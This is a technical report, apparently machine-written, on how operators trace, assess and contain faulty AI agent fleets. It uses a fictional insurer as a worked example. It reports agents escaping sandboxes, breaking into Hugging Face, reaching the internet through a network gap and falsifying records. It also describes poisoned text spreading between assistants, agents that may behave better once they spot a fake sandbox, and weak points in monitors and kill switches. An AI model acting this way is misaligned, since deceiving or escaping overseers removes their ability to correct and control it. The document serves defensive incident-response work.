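
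Missing entries are harder to deal with because the tree shows no gap where an unregistered agent should be. The most practical safeguard is to issue keys only to registered agents. An unregistered agent would then have to use another agent's key, which might show up as unusual activity on that key.

A permanent log also makes it hard to delete personal data. Storing only hashes doesn't fully solve this, because someone could hash every possible claim number and look for a match. The insurer can prevent that by adding a long random value to each claim number before hashing it. When it has to delete the data, it destroys the random value, which leaves a hash that nobody can connect to the claim.

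### How two designs record forks

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes working software from Amazon that stores agents in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A shared ledger lists each agent, its parent, and the permissions it has received. An agent's name includes its parent's name, so "alice/main/worker" is a child of "alice/main". A responder can find every agent that alice/main started, directly or through its children, by searching for names that begin with "alice/main/".

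Every agent also has a log of numbered, timestamped records, which only the surrounding software can write. To fork an agent, someone chooses a point in its log. The new agent inherits the conversation up to that point and the source's copy of its role instructions. Its permissions can't exceed the source's. If the insurer had used L3M, the fraud agent's history would begin with the claims agent's records up to the March fork, so responders could look there for February's fault. The ledger and the logs remain after an agent is retired.

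Operators can also trace shared instructions. Agents in the same role each work from their own copy of a common set of files, and Git records which version each agent copied and what it changed. Agents can edit their copies, but only a human can publish changes to the common files. If the common files contained a false statement, responders could see which agents had copied it.

L3M covers only the agents that run on it, and it assumes the shared repository is trustworthy. Git links each version to earlier ones by hashes, but someone with full control of a repository can rewrite its history. Others would notice only if they had kept an earlier hash, so storing signed copies elsewhere would still be worthwhile.

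*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a different kind of record, in which a lineage is a signed sequence of releases. An owner can clone an agent, fork someone else's lineage, start from a clean template or combine parts of several parents. The new agent may inherit skills, prompts and tests, but it gets its own identity, keys, memory and list of permissions. Facts about its identity come from signed manifests, not from the model's account of itself. This is a position paper, and nobody has reported building the system.

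The designs differ in how many parents an agent can have. Yang's agents can have several, names in L3M show only one, and Zhu and Wang's registry allows exactly one. Having a single parent makes it easier to determine what an agent is allowed to do. But a model merged from two others can inherit a fault from either, so a registry used for incident response should list every parent.

### Which standards are ready to use

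NIST's August post recommends that companies start with two established standards, OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. With OAuth 2.0, a service gives a program a token that allows limited access without a user's password. SPIFFE gives each running program a name and a short-lived credential to prove it. Operators often give all copies of a program the same SPIFFE name, so the insurer would need to add an instance number to tell its claims agents apart.

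The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on extensions. Its WIMSE group deals with the identity of workloads that operate across several systems. The "transaction tokens" proposed in a draft would carry information about who authorised a request as one program calls another. According to Flanagan, identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, which included an exploratory session on tracing delegation and interaction between agents.

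The A2A protocol lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, provider, web address and skills. The card describes a service, which could have a thousand running instances. Malkapuram and colleagues argue that current cards are easy to forge. They propose adding a signature and an identifier computed from the agent's public key, its provider's domain and the time. A copy of the agent that includes its private key could still use the same card.

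NIST has not yet produced a standard for agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask what information an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or change with the task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November. A project to demonstrate the technology was still at the planning stage. The centre has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on the related problem of stolen tokens.

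| Proposal or standard | Status in late 2026 | Does it record descent? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, SPIFFE | In use | No |
| A2A Agent Cards | In use | No |
| Transaction tokens | Draft | No, only the chain of calls behind a request |
| Chan and colleagues' identifiers | Proposal | Yes, through links to ancestors and descendants |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | Proposal | No, only who authorised the agent |
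| Malkapuram and colleagues' log | Proposal | No, only actions |
| Zhu and Wang's registry | Research prototype | Yes, one parent |
| L3M | Working research software | Yes, one parent, and forks keep the earlier history |
| Yang's signed releases | Proposal | Yes, several parents |

Standards already in use give an operator a program's name and permissions, but not its origin. The insurer would have to record descent itself, which is easiest when an agent starts, because the launching software can then log which agent or person requested it and which files are being copied. Without that record, responders can sometimes infer a fork from similar prompts or code, but they will have trouble establishing when it happened.

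## How does an operator work out which agents are affected?

Records of descent show where each agent came from. To find every agent that a fault could have reached, responders also need to know what each agent read, wrote and sent, and when. A provenance graph records this. Its nodes are agents and the things they use or produce, such as notes, files and messages, and each link has a direction, a type and a time. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a provenance graph for agents' shared memory with eight types of node and ten types of link, including "derived from", "summarized from" and "read by".

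Security investigators searched such graphs long before AI agents existed. *ProPatrol* (2018) explains that backward tracking starts from a suspicious event and looks for its cause, while forward tracking looks for everything the attack affected. King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, used both methods to follow a worm and an email virus from computer to computer on a local network. Responders who have identified a faulty update or a false note can use forward tracking to find the agents it reached.

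### Searching forward in time

The affected set is everything responders can reach from the faulty items by following links forward in time. A fault can't travel along a link that an agent used before the fault arrived, so each link on a path must be at least as late as the one before it.

Let T(x) be the earliest time at which the fault could have reached item x. For the starting items, T is the time they became faulty. For any other item v,

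T(v) = the earliest time t of any link u → v for which t ≥ T(u)

The affected set contains every item that has a T. Responders can find it in four steps.

1. List the starting items and the time each became faulty. If the time is uncertain, use the earliest possible one.
2. Choose the types of link that could carry this kind of fault.
3. Go through the links of those types in order of time. If the sender is already in the set, add the receiver and note the time.
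4. Stop at the end of the records. If agents were still working during the search, repeat it with the new records until it adds nothing.

Responders who go through events in time order need only one pass, because anything that could have affected an agent comes earlier in the list. Clocks on different servers can disagree by a few seconds, so responders should assume that events that close together could have happened in either order.

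The starting items and links depend on the fault.

| Fault | Starting items | Links to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bad software release | The release | Installations and forks, then whatever those agents wrote, sent or started |
| Stolen key | The key, from the earliest time an attacker could have had it | Every system that accepts the key, then whatever agents read from those systems |
| False note | The note | Reads, summaries, messages, instructions to sub-agents, training runs |

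Every item also needs a timestamp. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for tracing agents' memory, records when each memory entry was created. If agents can edit old notes, the operator also needs the time of each edit. Otherwise, a note from January with a false sentence added in June will look harmless.

Some links, such as an email from a claims agent to a garage, lead outside the operator's systems. Responders can't continue the search there, but they should keep a list of these links so that they know whom to contact.

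### A worked example

Suppose the insurer releases a faulty update to 200 of its 1,000 claims agents at nine in the morning. Some of the 200 write notes in the shared database, and the first tainted note appears at eleven. During the day, 150 other agents read the database, but 50 of them finish reading before eleven. Twenty of the remaining 100 then start three sub-agents each. No other agents start any.

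| Step | Agents added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that installed the update | 200 | 200 |
| Other agents that read the database after the first tainted note | 100 | 300 |
| Sub-agents that those readers then started | 60 | 360 |

A search by software version finds only the first 200 of the 360 affected agents and misses the other 160, or 44%. Rolling back the update would not help those 160, because their software is sound. A search that ignored time would return 410 agents, because it would also include the 50 early readers.

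The count of 100 readers includes every agent that opened the database after eleven, on the assumption that any of them could have seen a tainted note. If the log shows which notes each agent received, responders can leave out the agents that received only untainted ones.

### How a fault passes between agents

Shared files can carry a fault between agents that have no common memory and never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 AI assistants. Each assistant had its own user and a private memory, and the assistants were connected only through files that their users passed on. The researchers put adversarial text in one file and tracked how far it spread.

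An assistant that read a tainted file usually stored its message in memory, with the share ranging from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. How far the message spread depended more on whether assistants came across a tainted file, which happened in 18% to 55% of reads by clean assistants. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three tainted files, the message reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running the two most susceptible models.

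The spread was uneven. In the larger simulations, 53% of affected assistants did not pass the text on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the 30 cases in its run. Responders should therefore start with the files and notes that have had the most readers. They also shouldn't assume that an outbreak is over because transmission has stopped, since some chains stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed when someone opened an old file. These rates are for text that the researchers had optimised separately for each model, so an accidental error would probably spread less.

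Agents also pass on unfinished work. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave four models 20 tasks in which they could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, the models did so 0–5% of the time. When they took over from another agent that had already begun to act unsafely, the rate rose to 40–95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful result. The experiment suggests that a fleet with a good record on ordinary tasks may act unsafely once one agent does. The researchers produced the unsafe work with a modified model, so the experiment doesn't show how often such handovers occur naturally.

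Wu and colleagues also reviewed 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that some runs meant to be separate could exchange data. A provenance graph based on the intended design would lack those links. Disabling one channel may not stop a problem from spreading between agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents bad goals and switched off their memory, but some agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

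There seem to be no comparable figures for generated code or training data, though *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) includes both poisoned training data and reusable agent code among the ways a hidden fault can spread. If one of the insurer's faulty agents writes a script that calculates repair costs, other agents may run it for months after that agent is gone. Responders therefore have to treat the script itself as faulty and look for all its users.

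Training data can widen the set further. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on last year's claims and ten of the 100,000 examples came from affected agents, every agent that runs the new model belongs in the affected set. Those ten examples may have had no noticeable effect on the model, but responders can't determine that from the provenance graph.

### Which exposed agents have actually changed?

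The search finds exposed agents, which are those the fault could have reached. An exposed agent may not have changed, meaning that its software, memory or behaviour is different as a result of the fault. In the file-sharing experiment, nearly a third of GPT-5.6 Luna's encounters with a tainted file left the assistant's memory free of the file's message. Responders have three main ways to find out which agents have changed.

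An operator can compare each agent with a known-good manifest, which is a quick and reliable way to find altered code, prompts and tools. The comparison works less well for memory, which is supposed to change as the agent works, so a difference from last week's copy means little. It also fails if the fault was already present when someone signed the manifest. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the operator may have only a version name to compare, and the provider may have changed the model without changing the name.

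Responders can also replay an agent's work with and without the suspect item, using dummy tools so that no real payments go out. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions this way in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. The two runs in each pair were identical except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. Later agents saw a running summary and the message they were answering.

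Comparing paired runs, one with a hostile start and one with a constructive start, revealed an effect that scanning the memory had missed. A standard toxicity scanner passed every summary from both sets of runs, but later replies averaged 0.141 for toxicity (on a scale from 0 to 1) after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The gap was still about 0.1 when later agents saw only the summary. However, hostility is easier to score than most faults, and a responder looking for wrong decisions on claims would need a way to measure those.

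Replay can mislead because agents don't always do the same thing twice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) says the outcome may depend on the model version, the random seed, the state of the tools and documents, and which of the provider's systems handled the request. Responders should therefore run each version many times. If the provider has retired the model, they may be unable to repeat the original conditions.

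The remaining method is a behavioural test, in which responders give an agent sample tasks and check the results. This can reveal a fault whose source nobody has found. Its main weakness is that it can miss a dormant fault, which has no visible effect until certain conditions occur. Matsuoka points out that these conditions may involve a date, a specific tool or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation, so testers can't try every combination. Also, a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent with tools.

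| Method | Finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a manifest | Altered code, prompts, tools and settings | False notes, changes to a hosted model, faults older than the manifest |
| Replay with and without the suspect item | Changes in behaviour caused by that item | Other causes, rare effects, conditions that nobody can recreate |
| Behavioural tests | Visible faults from any cause | Dormant faults, and faults that look like ordinary mistakes |

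An agent with a dormant fault can still pass it to other agents. In one of Matsuoka's scenarios, agents that can only draft text can do little damage themselves, but they can pass the fault to agents with access to company systems, which can do more. If the insurer tested its agents only for wrong payments, it would clear every agent that can't make payments, including any that carry the fault.

Passing a behavioural test shouldn't be enough to remove an agent from the affected set, because a single bad result can show that an agent has changed, but any number of good results leaves some doubt. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* makes a similar point about recovery, which must address every place where the fault could become active again, whereas an attacker needs only one. A complete log showing that the agent never received the tainted note is much better evidence than a passed test.

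### What evidence to save first

The usual rule in computer forensics is to first save the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems, though they have not yet tested their proposed order in real investigations. It starts with the memory of the processor running the model, which responders can rarely recover. The table lists the rest of the order in simplified form.

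| Evidence, most short-lived first | What responders can do |
|---|---|
| Context window: all the text the model received for one request | Log it before any incident, because it is usually lost when the request ends |
| Network and tool traffic | Record it as it passes |
| Memory of the running agent software | Copy it before shutting the agent down |
| Logs | Turn off automatic deletion and make a copy |
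| Shared notes and documents | Take a dated snapshot before agents change them |
| Transcripts and private memory | Copy them together with the logs |
| Model weights and training records | Ask the provider early to keep them |

The evidence most likely to explain an incident is often the hardest to get. For example, a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't examine the weights or the training data.

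In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, leaves on disk. They copied the disk after each action and compared the copies. Transcripts were the most useful source, because they recorded messages, tool calls and some of the model's reasoning. When a user deleted a conversation, OpenClaw only renamed its transcript, so investigators could still read it.

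OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours at startup, so a responder who restarts it to see whether that fixes the problem may destroy evidence. By default, its register of sub-agents may drop an entry an hour after creating it, although the sub-agent's transcript often survives. OpenClaw doesn't store the full context window, so investigators have to estimate its contents from memory files and earlier messages.

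### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Responders can ask an agent what it read and why it acted, and use the answer to decide where to look, but they shouldn't rely on it to clear agents. Agents may falsify their records, as some did in July 2026. An agent can also be wrong without trying to deceive, because the model generates its explanation as text and may have no access to the original source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how information can lose its origin when agents condense what they have read into short notes. The agent may then treat a stranger's claim as something it knows.

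An agent's reasoning log may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcripts contained the full reasoning for only some models, because several leading providers return only a summary.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's explanation of its actions helps an investigator. The test used 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank, such as sending money to an account. Two language models read the records and tried to work out where a detail such as the account number had come from. Adding the agent's explanation to the tool log didn't improve the results. GPT-5.6 Luna found the right records in 60 cases without the explanation and 55 with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 64 to 63.

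The agents had also cited their sources with labels such as "in-3". In 28 cases, nobody could tell which record a label meant without a table linking the two. When Yun and colleagues withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those guesses were right. With the table, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases.

A simple program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly, and it left a question open when the records didn't contain the answer. Responders should use programs like this to build the affected set where they can. Language models are still useful for reading long transcripts, but each link they propose needs a record to support it.

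### How missing records widen the set

If a log is missing, responders have to assume that every link it could have recorded may exist. Suppose the insurer has lost the database's read log for the day of the faulty update. It knows that 500 of the 800 agents without the update had access to the database and were running after eleven o'clock. It must now count all 500 as affected, instead of just the 100 known readers, along with any sub-agents the 500 started. The affected set grows from 360 agents to at least 760, even though the fault has spread no further.

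*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, already applies a similar rule. If it can't trace a piece of data to a known source, it labels the source as unknown and treats it as hostile from then on.

A log of an agent's tool calls can look complete but omit notes that the agent read. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines such logs. When an agent requests a note with a tool, the log records the request. But in many systems, the surrounding software selects relevant notes and inserts them into the prompt automatically, so there is no tool call to record. A responder who relied on the log would conclude that the agent had never read those notes. Operators can prevent this by logging what the software inserts, and common monitoring standards already have a category for it.

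Responders can look for altered records by comparing sources that should agree. In OpenClaw, both the log and the transcript record tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that if a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. Once responders find one alteration, they should assume a gap in the records that starts at the earliest time the culprit could have changed them. A signed copy of the log stored elsewhere may let them shorten that gap.

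### Including too many agents or too few

Including a sound agent costs the insurer the work that the agent would have done. Leaving out a changed agent allows it to keep making mistakes and perhaps to spread the fault again. Let p be the chance that an exposed agent has changed, C the cost of isolating it, and M the cost of leaving it running if it has changed. Isolation is worthwhile if p × M is greater than C, that is, if

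p > C / M

Suppose isolating an agent delays $200 worth of work. If a changed agent could make $20,000 in wrong payments, the insurer should isolate any agent with more than a 1% chance of having changed. If the agent only drafts letters that staff check, and a fault would likely cost $800, the threshold is 25%.

In the example with the missing read log, perhaps one in five of the 500 agents with access read a tainted note. If 69% of those readers adopted it, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, each of the 500 agents would have about a 14% chance of being affected. That is high enough to justify stopping an agent from making payments, but not from drafting letters. The probabilities are rough, but the two thresholds are far enough apart that precise figures would rarely change the decision. The estimate of M matters more, and it should include the harm done if the agent passes the fault on.

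An operator can include many agents in the affected set and still let some of them work. *MAP-Graph* takes a similar approach to notes. It marks every note that derives from a bad source instead of deleting it, then blocks high-risk actions that depend on a marked note. In a test with 2,700 artificial tasks, it made exactly the right decision, such as allowing, blocking or rechecking an action, 73% of the time. It allowed about 90% of the harmless tasks and held up the rest. The software cleared its graph after every task, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on months of records from a large fleet.

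A larger set also takes longer to investigate. Security researchers call the underlying problem dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks, describes how it arises in long-running programs. If investigators can't tell which input led to which output, they have to link each input to everything the program did afterwards. The resulting graphs can have more than a million links, according to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), and most of the activity in them may be routine.

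Agents that work for days have the same problem. If one of the insurer's agents reads a tainted note while handling the 12th of its 40 daily claims, responders may have to recheck that claim and the 28 after it. If the agent starts each claim with an empty context and writes nothing to its own memory, they need to recheck only the 12th. *HADES* and *ProPatrol* both divide long-running activity into smaller units for this reason.

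Shared memory can make the search for affected agents almost useless. If all 1,000 agents read and write the same notes every hour, a fault that appears in the morning could reach every agent by the afternoon, and the affected set would then be the whole fleet. The insurer could instead give each of ten regions its own database and log anything that passes between them. A false note in one region would then expose about 100 agents, plus any others that the log shows received it. The agents would lose some knowledge from other regions, so the insurer would have to decide whether smaller incidents are worth that loss.

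## How quickly can a fleet be stopped or isolated?

An agent depends on several systems, and responders can cut it off from any of them. Which one they choose determines how fast the agent stops, what keeps running without it, and whose help they need.

### Where an agent can be stopped

| Stopping point | What it halts | What can keep running | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The agent's next decision | Scripts and jobs the agent has already started | The model provider, or the operator through its own key |
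| Orchestrating software, which starts agents and runs their loops | New agents and further steps | Sub-agents on other platforms, and anything else that has the keys | The operator or the platform |
| Credentials | Requests to systems that check them | Reasoning, local work, sessions that a service has already opened | Whoever issues the credential, and the services that accept it |
| Network | Traffic across the blocked boundary | Work inside the boundary, and traffic on permitted routes | The operator or the cloud company |
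| Tools | One kind of action, such as payments | Every other kind of action | The tool's owner, or the operator for its own connections |
| Queued and scheduled work | Actions that haven't happened yet | The agents, which can add more to the queue | Whoever runs the queue |

Cutting off model output comes closest to a universal stop, because an agent can't choose its next step without it. But a script the agent has already written can still run without the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders had to end six workloads that agents had created in its computing cluster, as well as the test runs.

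Suppose the insurer rents its model from one company, runs its agents on another company's cloud and pays claims through a bank. None of the three suppliers can stop everything. If the claims and fraud agents share a key, the model provider can't stop one without stopping the other. The cloud company can shut down the servers but can't cancel payments already waiting at the bank. The insurer would be better off sending all model requests through its own gateway, where it could refuse them without contacting a supplier.

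The provider still needs a way to shut off a model for all users. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, recommended that developers keep control over access to their models. It also called for dedicated teams to prepare for problems found after release.

Cloud companies offer several ways to stop or isolate an agent. Google Cloud advises customers who suspect an intrusion to disable the service accounts and keys involved, add policies that deny access to the affected resources, and put a perimeter around databases so that data can't leave. To remove a compromised agent's identity, the customer deletes the instance that runs the agent. Google Cloud calls this guidance informal and warns that the steps might disrupt operations. Responders should copy the agent's working memory before they delete the instance.

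If the insurer's agents were making wrong payments, the insurer should probably first switch off the payment tool and hold the payment queue. That would prevent most of the harm within seconds, and the agents could keep reading documents and drafting letters while responders investigated. If someone had stolen the agents' keys, switching off one tool would do little, so the insurer would need to start by revoking those keys.

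### One containment sequence, step by step

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes a containment sequence that starts automatically when an agent strays far enough from its normal behaviour. For example, a claims agent could trigger it by suddenly approving ten times as many payments as usual.

1. **Snapshot.** A prepared program copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage. For agent 417, these include half-finished claims and payments it has not yet sent.
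2. **Deny-all policy.** The program adds a rule to the agent's role, the named set of permissions under which it acts. The rule refuses every request. The role itself remains, so investigators can see what agent 417 was allowed to do.
3. **Quarantine notice.** The program tells the workflows that depend on agent 417 that it is no longer available.
4. **Fallback.** Each of those workflows has a circuit breaker, which stops sending work to a component that has failed. Agent 417's claims go to a member of staff instead of causing errors.

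The second step is needed because AWS warns that an agent can restart with the same identity and permissions after its process is ended. AWS also warns against relying on people to carry out the quarantine, since the agent may continue for hours while they respond.

A shared role causes the same problem as a shared key, because the policy meant for agent 417 would stop every agent with that role. The policy also covers only requests that AWS checks. Agent 417 could still use a key to an outside email service, and if its model came from another company, it could keep reasoning and sending messages. The insurer therefore needs a list of each agent's outside keys and a way to disable them in the same step.

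### When saving evidence first is too slow

For a single agent, taking the snapshot first adds little risk. Each of the insurer's agents finishes a claim every 36 minutes on average, so there is about a 1 in 18 chance that agent 417 finishes another during a two-minute snapshot. But the whole fleet finishes about 56 claims in that time. If the storage system can copy only ten agents at a time, snapshots of all 1,000 take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

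When a fault affects many agents or is still spreading, responders should usually block the agents before copying their state. Blocking need not destroy much evidence, because a deny-all policy or a disabled tool leaves an agent's memory in place, and many platforms can freeze a running program without erasing its state. Ending the process or deleting the instance does destroy that evidence, but responders can wait to do either until they have taken a snapshot.

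Blocking an agent before taking a snapshot carries some risk. The agent may react to repeated refusals, for instance by rewriting its notes, and the snapshot would then contain the new version. Freezing the agent avoids this. If the platform can't freeze it, responders should block its access to shared memory along with everything else. In either case, an operator risks losing less evidence if it continuously copies its logs to storage the agents can't change.

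### Measures short of a full stop

Some agents are dangerous to stop suddenly. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trading agent shut down halfway through a series of trades, leaving the firm exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. The proposed control system, also called MI9, has four levels of containment.

| Level | What changes | At the insurer |
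|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent continues to work, but the system records more and a person checks high-risk decisions | Staff approve each large payment |
| Limits on planning | The agent finishes its current task but can't set new goals or make new plans until someone has reviewed it | The agent completes one claim and takes no more |
| Limits on tools | The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions | It can look up a policy but not change it |
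| Isolation | The agent moves to a controlled environment where tools return realistic but fake results | It "pays" claims, but no money moves |

MI9 terminates an agent only for critical violations that these measures have failed to contain. Isolation also lets investigators watch what the agent does next, although an agent that recognises the fake results may behave better than it otherwise would.

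The containment level depends partly on how independent the agent is. MI9 scores twelve capabilities from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent retains between sessions). The Agency-Risk Index is the total divided by the maximum of 36. A claims agent that scored 6 for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 6 for continuity would have an index of 15/36, or about 0.42, which is in the second of four tiers (0.25 to 0.50). For the same violation, an agent in a higher tier gets stricter containment. The index doesn't measure how much money an agent can move, so an operator choosing a level also has to consider the business impact, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

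If MI9 takes a tool away from a parent agent, it may also have to take it from the parent's sub-agents, since the parent could otherwise ask one of them to use it. Which descendants should lose their authority depends on how they received it. MI9 can also monitor a parent more closely after one of its sub-agents commits a violation, and it can contain several agents jointly when together they break a rule that none of them breaks alone.

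Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and compared it with two combinations of existing monitoring and policy software.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | LangSmith with Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempts blocked while running | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

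MI9 detected almost every violation but blocked fewer than six in ten. The blocking rate matters more to a responder, because an unblocked payment goes out even if MI9 detected it.

The evaluation is weak evidence of how well MI9 would contain a real fleet. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs, and another instance of the same family of models judged the results. The reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of detections that were wrong, but an operator needs to know how often sound work sets off an alarm, which depends on how much sound work there is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 needs testing in live systems, requires extra computing and can monitor less of what agents do when their internal steps are hidden.

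### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has published the most specific figure for how quickly a large operator can stop its agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026, says that for research, OpenAI relies on a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system tracks every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

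The halt takes effect when a job next requests model output. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions in a cache instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

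The check is part of the software that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. That would have helped in July, when OpenAI had to find and stop many separate workloads. The system also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs using the most advanced models get no output until Control Room is working again.

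The 35 seconds apply only to OpenAI's research. Its services for customers have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model, so the insurer can't assume that calling its provider would stop its agents as quickly. The halt also doesn't stop anything that no longer needs the model, such as a script or a scheduled transfer.

The halt itself may account for little of the total delay in stopping an agent. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have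 ended the run but failed.

That was faster than on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stops. But detection and review took only 18 minutes in September, so most of the delay came after a person was already looking at the problem.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second such pause in less than three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that the company had stopped all output from these models until it had strengthened its systems further. Before restarting, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, so that a failure in one alone would not let an agent out. A research laboratory can tolerate an eleven-day pause like this one more easily than a company whose customers are waiting for payments.

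### What each minute of delay costs

The table applies the growth formula for worms, 2^(d/T), to a fast fault and a slow one. Here d is the delay and T is the doubling time.

| Delay | Growth if the number doubles every 10 minutes | Growth if it doubles every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1.04 times | 1.003 times |
| 15 minutes | 2.8 times | 1.09 times |
| 30 minutes | 8 times | 1.2 times |
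| 1 hour | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| 2½ hours | Over 32,000 times | 2.4 times |

With a ten-minute doubling time, a 35-second delay increases the number of affected agents by about 4%, while an hour's delay multiplies it by 64. A fault that began in one of the insurer's 1,000 agents would reach nearly all of them in under two hours, so it would have few agents left to reach well before the delay in the last row. The agent in OpenAI's September incident was not spreading a fault this way, but a similar delay would be disastrous if an agent were.

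Operators would therefore gain much more by deciding faster than by cutting the 35 seconds to zero. Even Microsoft's 60-minute target for a first containment action is too slow for the fast fault, though adequate for the slow one. An operator rarely knows the doubling time at the start of an incident, which strengthens the case for limiting in advance how fast agents can start or message other agents.

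Government agencies have also begun to press for faster containment of agents used by attackers. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had found attackers using agents to break into organisations across government and critical infrastructure. A victim can't stop these agents at the model or revoke their owner's keys, so it can only close its own accounts and connections. CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorization, presumably so that responders don't have to find someone to approve a disconnection during an attack. The same advice would suit an operator whose own agents are the problem.

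### False alarms and interrupted work

A monitor that stops agents too readily can do more harm than the faults it finds. If one in a thousand of the insurer's 40,000 daily claims sets off a false alarm, staff get 40 a day. Pausing only the agent concerned for 30 minutes each time loses 20 of the fleet's 24,000 daily agent-hours, less than 0.1% of its capacity. Pausing the whole fleet each time would leave it idle for 20 hours a day.

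The more agents a stop affects, the more evidence it should require. A weak signal can justify pausing one agent, but a fleet-wide stop needs several agents showing the same fault or proof that a component they share is faulty. Monitoring each kind of agent against its own normal behaviour reduces false alarms. For example, AWS suggests watching how much email a customer-service agent sends and the commands a coding agent runs.

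False alarms also do less harm if work can resume easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work on one problem for a long time. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless alone, and it can pause a session and alert the user. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt less.

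This arrangement is weak because the user wants the task finished. That may be acceptable when there is a small doubt about one session, but someone outside the project should decide whether an agent continues if it shows signs of getting around its restrictions. OpenAI's staff let a run continue on 27 June after an alert, and its agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

Even a justified stop can leave work in a bad state. If the insurer freezes an agent that has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, another agent may pay the claim again. Letting agents finish their current task avoids this, but is unsafe if the task itself is the problem. The insurer could instead give every payment a unique number that the bank accepts only once. Then responders could stop agents at any moment, and whoever took over the claim could retry the payment without paying twice.

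### Who can stop the whole fleet

A command that stops every agent is an attractive target. Someone who stole it could shut down the insurer's claims service, or threaten to do so unless the insurer paid. A system that fails closed is even easier to abuse, because an attacker can stop the agents just by disabling it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the control mechanisms in their own system could be attacked.

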